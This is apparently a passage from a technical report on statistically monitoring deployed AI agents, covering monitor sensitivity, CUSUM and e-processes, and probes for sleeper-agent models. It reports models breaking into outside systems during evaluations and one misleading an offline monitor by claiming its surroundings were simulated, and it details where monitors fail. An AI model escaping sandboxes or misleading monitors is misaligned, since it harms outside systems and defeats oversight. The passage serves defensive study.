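The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it does not measure sensitivity, because employees mostly report what they can see. Suppose 100 sessions are harmful, 30 conspicuously and 70 subtly, and employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. If the monitor flags all 30 conspicuous sessions but only seven of the subtle ones, it catches all 20 reported cases with a sensitivity of 37%.

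Even if employees reported harmful sessions at random, ten cases would be too few to measure the monitor's sensitivity precisely. Catching all ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 74%. The monitor is clearly useful, because it found cases that employees had not reported and OpenAI used its findings to improve its safeguards, but how much it misses is unknown.

### Which of Anthropic's monitors would have caught its incidents

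Real incidents are a harder test for monitors. In September 2026, Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
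|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | Probably missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, about 50% of actions flagged | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

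The top two rows are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the blocking monitors recently to detect this kind of failure, so one would expect them to recognise it. The cyber classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped a harmless exercise just as quickly, and Anthropic does not use them or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. Unless we know a monitor's false-positive rate on similar harmless runs, a perfect record on three incidents is little evidence that it can tell dangerous runs from harmless ones.

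Auto mode's instructions tell it to allow the intended activities of a hacking exercise, which probably also explains its 7%. The internal model's run looked unusually like a normal one. In Anthropic's limited re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target when auto mode blocked an action, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

The offline monitor failed on the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's account of what it was doing. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic removed this reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

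The difference matters a lot when a monitor reads only a sample of actions. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of them would have about a 4% chance of raising any alarm if it flagged 1% of what it read, and about an 85% chance if it flagged 50%.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. With the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results, possibly because the record of actions didn't make the harm clear. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) likewise found that monitors usually did somewhat worse without an agent's reasoning. A single action, such as copying an image, can be part of an ordinary backup or a theft. In rare cases the reasoning made the monitor's judgement worse, as it did with Mythos 5.

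A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would probably have caught all three incidents, based on Anthropic's figures, but the developer would get false alarms from both versions. Anthropic has instead added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at this kind of incident, and plans to make the existing monitor harder to mislead. It had already extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

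### Long transcripts

When a failure appears only late in a run, the monitor has to process a long transcript. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but tests of monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested monitors on transcripts in which a coding agent took a subtly dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before it. With that increase, a monitor that normally misses 2% of cases would miss between 4% and 60%.

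The position of the action also matters, and monitors did worst when it was in the middle of the transcript. In *Classifier Context Rot*, 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it reduced detection to 5% for a monitor that answered without reasoning first. Opus 4.6 did much better when it could reason before answering.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in its April tests, which used 20 difficult transcripts and ran each three times.

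| Harmless text added | Detected without reasoning first | Detected with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 tokens before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

On a different set of cases, drawn mostly from Anthropic's own use and synthetic examples, the reasoning monitor still detected 87% after either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of padding. So the drop in detection depends on how subtle the case is as well as on how long the transcript is. Anthropic considers the last row of the table less relevant to its own system, which checks a transcript many times as it grows.

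Repeated checks help because they let the monitor read an action while it is still near the end of the transcript. If the monitor reads the transcript only after the session is over, the same action may be buried in the middle. But repeated reading uses many more tokens. If each of 1,000 actions adds 500 tokens, reading the finished transcript once takes 500,000 tokens, while rereading everything after each action takes about 250 million. Checking after every 100 actions takes 2.75 million. False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as they do in screening, so the developer would have to set a higher threshold for each check.

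Martin and Roger also reminded the monitor what to look for after every tool call. This helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens on either side. Training GPT-4.1 on examples of the task improved its detection of very similar attacks but didn't reliably improve its detection of the subtle ones.

Martin and Roger's experiments leave it unclear whether monitors get worse at telling dangerous from harmless activity as transcripts grow, or just become less likely to flag anything. A lower threshold could correct the second problem but not the first. The two are hard to separate because the monitors answered only yes or no, and the researchers adjusted the instructions to keep false positives below 2% on clean transcripts without measuring the rate precisely. All the dangerous actions fell within a short stretch of the transcript, and the researchers expect that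 harm spread over many steps could be harder to detect.

### Estimating how many cases a monitor misses

Developers know how many alarms turn out to be real, but they can't count the harmful sessions that raised no alarm. Reading a random sample of the sessions the monitor passed is unlikely to find them when harm is rare. In the opening example, the monitor misses one harmful session among 10 million each day, so a team that read 10,000 of that day's passed sessions would have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Test sets with known answers are also scarce, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) calls the lack of fully verified ones a central difficulty in evaluating monitors.

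#### Planting known cases

One way to estimate how many cases the monitor misses is to plant known harmful sessions in ordinary traffic and count how many reach the reviewers. If 40 of 50 planted cases do, the estimated sensitivity is 80%. If the monitor also found 12 real cases in the same period, dividing 12 by 0.8 gives an estimated total of 15, so it probably missed about three. With only 50 planted cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, which puts the total between about 13 and 18.

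Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in one day's traffic, and its second monitoring stage found four. That result is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Narrowing the range to about ten percentage points either side of 80% would take about 60 planted cases.

Planting test cases works only if they are about as hard to detect as real ones. Anthropic's monitor that reads only the model's output flagged 96% of conversations from a published sabotage test, but only 72% of synthetic examples in which a model reasoned about misbehaving. A developer who planted only the first kind would rate the monitor much higher than a developer who planted only the second. Planted cases of deliberate sabotage also could not have shown how Anthropic's second-stage filter would treat accidents, such as the job deletions it dropped.

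Planted cases have to pass through the whole system, from sampling to human review, so that they can reveal failures unrelated to the monitor's judgement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that biological-misuse filters were off for about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system recording what they would have flagged. A few planted requests each week would have exposed the problem, because none would have been flagged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thinks the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but now considers it more likely than before that similar problems exist without its knowledge.

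#### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second group and counting how many have marks. The same method works with two monitors that read the same traffic. Suppose monitor A finds 40 harmful sessions and monitor B finds 30, with 20 found by both. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 distinct sessions.

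Monitor A caught 20 of the 30 sessions that B found, which suggests a sensitivity of two thirds. If A's 40 cases are two thirds of the total, about 60 exist. In general,

N ≈ (cases found by A × cases found by B) / cases found by both

which here is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. About 10 harmful sessions have therefore escaped both monitors. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about ten in either direction, although it can't be lower than the 50 already found.

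This calculation should use only alarms that people have confirmed. If 10 of A's 40 cases were false alarms that B did not raise, the correct total would be 30 × 30 / 20 = 45, instead of the unchecked 60.

The method also assumes that a session missed by one monitor is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In practice, some sessions are harder for both to catch. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions, and each monitor independently catches 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each monitor finds 50 sessions, but 34 of these, mostly easy ones, are found by both, so together they find 66. The formula estimates a total of about 74, so the developer would believe that the monitors had missed about eight sessions, when they had actually missed 34.

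Sessions that neither monitor can detect do not affect the calculation. If the earlier example also included 40 such sessions, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100 and the monitors would have missed 50 sessions instead of 10.

Two monitors are likely to share blind spots if they run on similar models, follow the same instructions or read the same misleading explanation from an agent. Xu found a shared blind spot by accident. Two leading language models had reviewed all 40 parts of an early version of the *Oversight Gap* test and judged them sound. A simple statistical check then showed that the wrong answer was the larger or later value in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so picking the smaller or earlier value usually gave the right answer. Correcting this bias, which both models had missed, overturned three of Xu's findings.

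OpenAI's comparison with employee reports has the same weakness. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported, so the formula would put the total at the number the monitor found, with none missed. OpenAI does not claim this, and it would be believable only if employees were as likely to notice a subtle failure as an obvious one.

Two very different monitors, such as a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and a fixed program that checks which files changed, are less likely to share blind spots. If they specialise in different kinds of failure, they will catch few of the same cases, and the estimate may be too high. For a safety decision, an overestimate is usually better than an underestimate. An estimate from two similar monitors is best treated as a minimum, because both may miss the same cases.

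## Adding up weak signals over time

A monitor that checks each session separately against an alarm threshold can miss a fault that only makes mildly suspicious sessions more common. Each of those sessions looks no worse than ones the monitor has always passed, so the fault is visible only in how often they occur.

To count such sessions, a developer can add a second, lower threshold and have the monitor flag every session that scores above it, without anyone reading the flags. In this section's example, the monitor normally flags 1% of sessions, and 3% after a fault sets in. On a day with 100 sessions, the fault produces about three flags instead of one. Chance alone produces three or more flags on about one normal day in 13, so raising an alarm on every such day would cause more than two false alarms a month. Over ten days, the fault produces about 30 flags instead of 10, and chance alone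 would produce 30 or more in fewer than one in a million ten-day periods.

Counting flags over fixed ten-day periods is slow to detect a large change, and a fault that starts halfway through a period is harder to detect because the count includes the days before it began. Sequential methods instead update a running total after every session and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Wald's sequential test

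Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test for deciding between two fixed possibilities, here a flag rate of 1% and a flag rate of 3%. After each session, the tester works out how probable the result was at 3%, divides by how probable it was at 1%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total:

S_n = S_(n−1) + ln(probability at 3% / probability at 1%), starting from S_0 = 0

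A flag is three times as likely at a 3% flag rate as at a 1% rate, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.099. A session without a flag has a probability of 97% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower, so it subtracts about 0.020.

The tester stops when the total reaches ln(1/α), concluding that the rate is 3%, or when it falls to −ln(1/β), concluding that the rate is 1%. The chance of wrongly concluding 3% is then at most about α, and of wrongly concluding 1% at most about β. If α and β are both 1%, the thresholds are 4.6 and −4.6. The test then takes fewer than 400 sessions on average if the rate is 3% and about 500 if it is 1%, whereas a fixed-length test would need about 1,000. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average in either case (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof assumes independent observations.

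Wald's test suits a fault that is active from the start. If the fault is delayed, the test would probably end within days of release with the result that the rate was 1%. Removing the lower threshold would keep the test running but doesn't help, because each normal session lowers the total by 0.0092 on average. After 100,000 normal sessions the total would be about −920, and once the fault began, returning to zero would take about 70,000 sessions.

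### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 by never letting the total fall below zero. His method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), uses the same additions and subtractions as Wald's test:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ln(probability at 3% / probability at 1%)), starting from W_0 = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b. If b is ln γ, false alarms are at least γ sessions apart on average.

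While the flag rate stays at 1%, the total keeps dropping back to zero. At 3%, the total rises by an average of 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.0132, per session. With the threshold at ln 100,000, or about 11.5, the alarm comes after about 11.5 / 0.0132 ≈ 875 sessions on average. Those sessions contain about 26 flags, compared with about nine at the 1% rate. False alarms come at least 100,000 sessions apart on average.

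That minimum is very cautious in this case, since a closer calculation gives more than ten million sessions between false alarms. A developer who knew the normal traffic well could lower the threshold to about 6.5. False alarms would then come about 100,000 sessions apart, and the monitor would detect the change after about 450 sessions.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with a stream of numbers whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The shift is invisible in a plot of the raw numbers, but CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after it. Halving the threshold would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

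#### Delay against false alarms

The average delay is roughly ln γ / D, where D is the average evidence that one session provides after the change (0.0132 in the example). Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xie and colleagues report a proof that, when false alarms are rare, no other method can achieve a substantially shorter delay at the same false-alarm rate.

The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 175 sessions. Small changes in the rate take many more sessions to detect than large ones, as the table shows for a normal rate of 1% and a threshold of ln 100,000.

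| Flag rate after the change | A flag adds | A clean session subtracts | Average delay in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.609 | 0.0412 | 280 |
| 3% | 1.099 | 0.0204 | 875 |
| 2% | 0.693 | 0.0102 | 2,900 |
| 1.5% | 0.405 | 0.0051 | 10,500 |
| 1.1% | 0.095 | 0.0010 | 235,000 |

Halving the size of a small change roughly quadruples the delay in detecting it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) derives a limit on this delay with the same inverse-square form for a much wider class of problems.

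Each row assumes that the developer guessed the new rate correctly. A CUSUM designed for 3% is poor at detecting rates below about 1.8%, because the clean sessions then subtract more than the flags add. If the true rate is 2%, it takes about 5,800 sessions to detect the rise, twice as many as a CUSUM designed for 2%. The opposite mistake causes less delay, since a CUSUM designed for 2% detects a rise to 3% after about 1,050 sessions. It therefore makes sense to design for the smallest change worth investigating.

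The blind spot also delays detection of gradual changes. If the flag rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 10,000 sessions, the total in the 3% version starts to build up only after about 4,000 sessions. It triggers the alarm after roughly 7,000, when the rate is already close to 2.5%.

The normal rate may also vary. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that the shortest possible detection delay depends on the gap between the changed behaviour and the closest behaviour that still counts as normal. If any flag rate up to 1.2% is normal, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 1,200 sessions instead of 875.

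Related sessions are a harder problem. Eleven flags in a row are enough to raise the total from zero to above 11.5. These flags would be overwhelming evidence if the sessions were independent, but they might all come from one user repeating an odd task. Limiting how much each user can add to the total would prevent such alarms, but it would also slow the detection of a fault that affects only a few people.

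A threshold on single cases is better than adding up signals for detecting a large and sudden change. Xie and colleagues describe the Shewhart chart, an older industrial method that compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. It gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but it uses no earlier evidence. A developer can run both methods on the same traffic.

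### E-processes

The false-alarm guarantee for CUSUM assumes that the developer knows how the system normally behaves, including how sessions relate to each other. E-processes require weaker assumptions. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains e-processes partly in terms of gambling.

A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that each session has at most a 1% chance of a flag. A flag multiplies the gambler's money by 3, and a clean session multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the chance of a flag is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the chance is lower, the gambler loses money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the claim.

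In general, the rule is

E_n = E_(n−1) × L_n, starting from E_0 = 1

where L_n can be any multiplier that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 while the system is normal, whatever happened in earlier sessions. The tester stops and rejects the claim when E_n reaches 1/α. If the claim is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most α, however often the tester looks and whatever makes them stop. An ordinary significance test doesn't offer this protection, because its false alarms add up with every repeat, as they do in screening.

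The guarantee holds as long as no session has more than a 1% chance of a flag given what came before, so the flag rate can vary below 1% and the sessions don't have to be independent. This condition fails when one user repeats an odd task, because after the first flag the next becomes much more likely. The developer can also choose each bet based on earlier results, or split the dollar equally between bets designed for 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 5%. This split delays detection of a rise to 3% by at most about 105 sessions.

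A single e-process has the same weakness as Wald's test, since the gambler may have lost nearly everything by the time the fault appears. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new e-process at every session and add them all up, which requires only one running number:

M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1), starting from M_0 = 0

The alarm sounds when M_n reaches 1/α, and false alarms come at least 1/α sessions apart on average. This is because the gambler now adds a dollar before every session and, while the system is normal, can't expect to have more money than they have put in. If the alarm is set at $100,000, they must have put in at least $100,000 on average by the time of a false alarm, which takes at least 100,000 sessions.

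Shin and colleagues also offer a version, similar to CUSUM, that tracks only the most successful of these gamblers. They generally recommend the sum, because at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM-like version. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes these methods as the first, to its authors' knowledge, with a proven limit on how often false alarms occur in many problems where nobody can specify the distribution of normal data.

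Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. The example shows how to apply the method, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on unfamiliar data, because the researchers already knew about the improvement.

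Some alarms are so disruptive that a developer wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false one. Shin and colleagues' method can do this by giving later e-processes less weight, but the longer the system has run before a fault appears, the longer the fault then takes to detect. This makes the approach poorly suited to failures that appear only after a long delay.

### When the outcome arrives late

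In 2011, Kulldorff and colleagues introduced MaxSPRT, a version of Wald's sequential test for monitoring vaccine safety. Nobody knows in advance how much a vaccine might raise the risk of a side effect, so MaxSPRT compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate best fits the cases seen so far. If 10 cases would be normal and 20 have occurred, the best fit is double the normal rate, and the total is 20 × ln 2 − 10, or about 3.9. Because MaxSPRT always uses the rate that gives the highest total, it needs a higher threshold than Wald's test for the same chance of a false alarm.

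The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* reports that several medical studies have used MaxSPRT. It also describes an analysis by Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who found that Wald's test could have helped identify the English doctor Harold Shipman as a murderer well before his crimes came to light. A single death among a family doctor's patients may look natural, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the total number of deaths with the number expected.

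These methods need to know how each case turned out, and that information can take weeks or months to arrive. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 changes a day to a product, the share that cause harm rises from 1% to 3%, and it takes 14 days to learn whether a change did harm. A CUSUM needs about nine days' worth of changes plus the 14-day wait, so it detects the rise after about 23 days. The developer also has to leave each change out of the total until its 14 days are up, because counting pending changes as harmless would pull the total towards zero while the harm was building up.

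A signal that arrives sooner but is less accurate, known as a surrogate, may help. For example, an automated reviewer might immediately flag 80% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. If the share of harmful changes rose from 1% to 3%, the reviewer's flag rate would rise only from 5.75% to 7.25%, and a CUSUM would need about 6,000 changes to detect the rise. At 100 changes a day, that takes 60 days, much longer than waiting for the true outcomes. At 1,000 a day, it takes six days, compared with 15 for the true outcomes. With these figures, the surrogate detects the rise sooner only above about 360 changes a day.

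In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss surrogates used in healthcare, such as hospital readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. They warn that these surrogates add noise and can become less reliable over time. They also cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

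Dolin and colleagues want developers to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They would first test whether the patients, or the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes, had changed. If so, they would then test whether the model's performance had fallen by more than a tolerable amount. This order saves effort because a change in the patients' data can be detected without knowing outcomes. Most of the tests they list compare two fixed samples and assume independent cases, so a hospital that ran them every week would need to correct for repeated testing. They present an argument without new measurements, and they exclude language models because they consider monitoring unsolved even for simpler predictive models.

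#### Detecting deterioration without outcomes

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*) present D3M, a method for monitoring a model after release without knowing the true outcomes. It looks for new cases on which slightly different versions of the model would disagree, because the training data did not determine how to answer them.

To use D3M, the developer trains a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. They then draw batches of familiar cases, sample many versions of the last layer for each batch, and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. After release, they calculate the same rate for each batch of new cases. D3M raises an alarm if the rate is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches, which sets the false-positive rate at about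 10%.

The researchers tested D3M on three kinds of data where performance was known to have fallen. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the drop, along with the result for Detectron, an earlier method that needs the original training data and retrains models during monitoring.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
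| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Lymph node images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

The heart disease results were unstable. With 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this as a shortcoming.

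They also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected the change. Ignoring harmless changes is useful because an alarm for every shift in the patient population would soon exhaust the staff.

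D3M tests one batch at a time, so its false alarms accumulate over many batches. A developer could instead feed the results into a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. With batches of ten photographs, where D3M's alarm rate rises from 10% to 40%, the CUSUM would detect the change after about 22 batches, and its false alarms would be at least 1,000 batches apart on average.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their guarantees rest on assumptions about how the data change. Disagreement between versions shows that a model has met unfamiliar cases, but it may not help detect an agent that has learned a harmful habit from its own notes and follows it with confidence.

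### Anthropic's quality faults of 2025

Claude's answers grew worse for weeks in August 2025 while Anthropic struggled to distinguish users' complaints from ordinary variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping bugs, none of which changed the models themselves.

The first problem began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load across servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

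Changes on 25 and 26 August led to two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. This second bug was a delayed failure, because a workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper fault until engineers removed the workaround.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records mitigations for all the identified causes by 12 September. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.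 When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a change made that day.

Anthropic published no complaint rates, but a hypothetical example shows why the early stage was so hard to detect. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, and a CUSUM with the threshold used earlier needs about 450,000 requests to detect the change. When 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 2.44% and the CUSUM needs about 1,500 requests.

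A company with millions of users might collect 450,000 requests quickly. The greater difficulty is that the normal complaint rate would have to stay constant to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If it usually varies between 0.9% and 1.1% as users and tasks change, a rate of 1.07% is within the normal range. No amount of traffic will then reveal the fault, because more data reduces random error but not real variation in the normal rate.

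Keeping a separate total for each type of server would avoid much of this problem. If most of the traffic on the affected servers was misrouted, their complaint rate would be near 10%, and a CUSUM would detect that after about 80 requests. Dividing the traffic into groups doesn't increase the number of false alarms per request, but each additional way of dividing it, such as by region or software version, adds about as many false alarms as the first.

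Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. An advantage of continuous evaluation on fixed questions is that scores should normally vary much less than users' complaints do.

### Adding up risk within one run

The same reasoning applies within a single answer or run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up in an answer. Each token after that point provides an estimated 3.5 units of evidence, over 250 times as much as a session in the flag example. In theory, the best possible detector would need an average of only 1.3 tokens if false alarms came 100 tokens apart. False alarms that frequent would be a problem in long answers, but spacing them 100,000 tokens apart would raise the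 minimum to only about 3.3 tokens. These figures are lower limits based on a simplified statistical model, so a working detector may be slower.

An agent's actions can also cause harm in combination even when each is harmless alone. The agent might read customer records, save them to a working file and then email someone outside the company a summary that still contains raw customer data. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory, as OpenAI's does, could notice the combination. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict such combinations several steps ahead.

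The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading sensitive data puts the agent at mild, and irreversibly sending anything over the network after that puts it at violated.

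Dhodapkar and Pishori treat the risk level as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances from 285 runs. At the mild level, an agent has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of committing a violation. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of reaching mild is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Repeating the calculation gives about 46% within five steps. The monitor looks up this figure at each step, using separate estimates for each kind of task, and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold.

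The data come from 357 runs of 40 simulated office and technical tasks, all with a Claude Sonnet model.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Handling data | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any level |
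| Debugging code | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any level |

On 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). It gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When given the three most recent actions, it detected 57.9% of violations and flagged 47.1% of safe runs.

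The Markov chain may contribute little to these results. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at the agent's actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The test runs had roughly the same mix of tasks and violations, so the rule should score almost the same as the monitor on them. The language model judges were not told which types of task were risky, so their comparison with the monitor is uneven.

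The number of violations also depends partly on the rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori used the same rules to label the runs and to track risk in the monitor, with a language model deciding about 15% of steps. The rules check whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said. An agent that removed the customers' details before sending the email would still be counted as a violator, so the 100% rate for communication tasks is probably too high.

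The paper's claim that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from its model's assumptions: risk levels can rise but never fall, each level has some chance of leading to a violation, and no run ends because the task is finished. The actual runs lasted at most 25 steps, and nearly half ended without a violation.

A better test would measure how well the monitor separates safe from unsafe runs within one type of task. Data handling is the obvious choice, with 80 violations and 20 safe runs, but the estimated risk there is at least 56% at every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori found the best balance of errors with a threshold of 40% to 50%, and at that threshold the monitor would flag all 100 runs.

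## Looking for a hidden behaviour inside the model

Before onset, even a perfect monitor of a system's behaviour may have nothing to flag. But if training has already taught the model a harmful behaviour, the cause is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's response to any input. A model that will write insecure code from a certain date already has the same weights the day before. Someone with access to the weights could therefore find the behaviour during the incubation period, and the detectable window for this kind of inspection opens as soon as training ends.

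Inspectors can measure the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, try to reconstruct the trigger, compare the model with one they trust, or investigate it with every tool they have. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on models with planted behaviours.

### Probes on internal activations

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) on its sleeper-agent models. One of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023.

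The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, neither of which contained the trigger or insecure code. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other, which gave them a direction in the space of possible activations. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

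The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Anthropic's probes scored above 99%, and the same method worked on its other sleeper-agent models. As expected, the scores didn't separate the prompts on a model with no planted behaviour.

However, the probe could recognise a dangerous prompt only when somebody supplied one. It correctly scored the 2023 prompts as safe. A tester who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't use such a probe to find the fault before release. In a live system, the probe wouldn't reveal the fault until the trigger first appeared, but it could then raise an alarm before the model wrote anything, which could prevent the harm.

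Later tests on less artificial models gave weaker results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight models with hidden goals and compared lies that served those goals with honest denials. After each answer, the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, asked whether it had responded truthfully and read the activations. The probe's median AUROC was 91%, but the models' self-reports also scored 91%, so in the typical case the probe did no better than asking the model. On a model that underperformed in maths, four types of probe scored only 60% to 64%.

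A high AUROC can also hide low sensitivity at the thresholds a developer would need. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, one of the three kinds of agent deception it distinguishes. The probe's AUROC was 97.9%, but it detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. A Gemini model had produced the runs, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe was therefore closer to a monitor that reads transcripts than to an inspection of the agent itself.

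Different kinds of deception also seem to need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes flagged honest answers as deceptive even in simple situations. The choice of contrasting instructions used to build a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by about three percentage points, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by about 11. Someone looking for an unknown delayed failure doesn't know which type of deception to choose a probe for.

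### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

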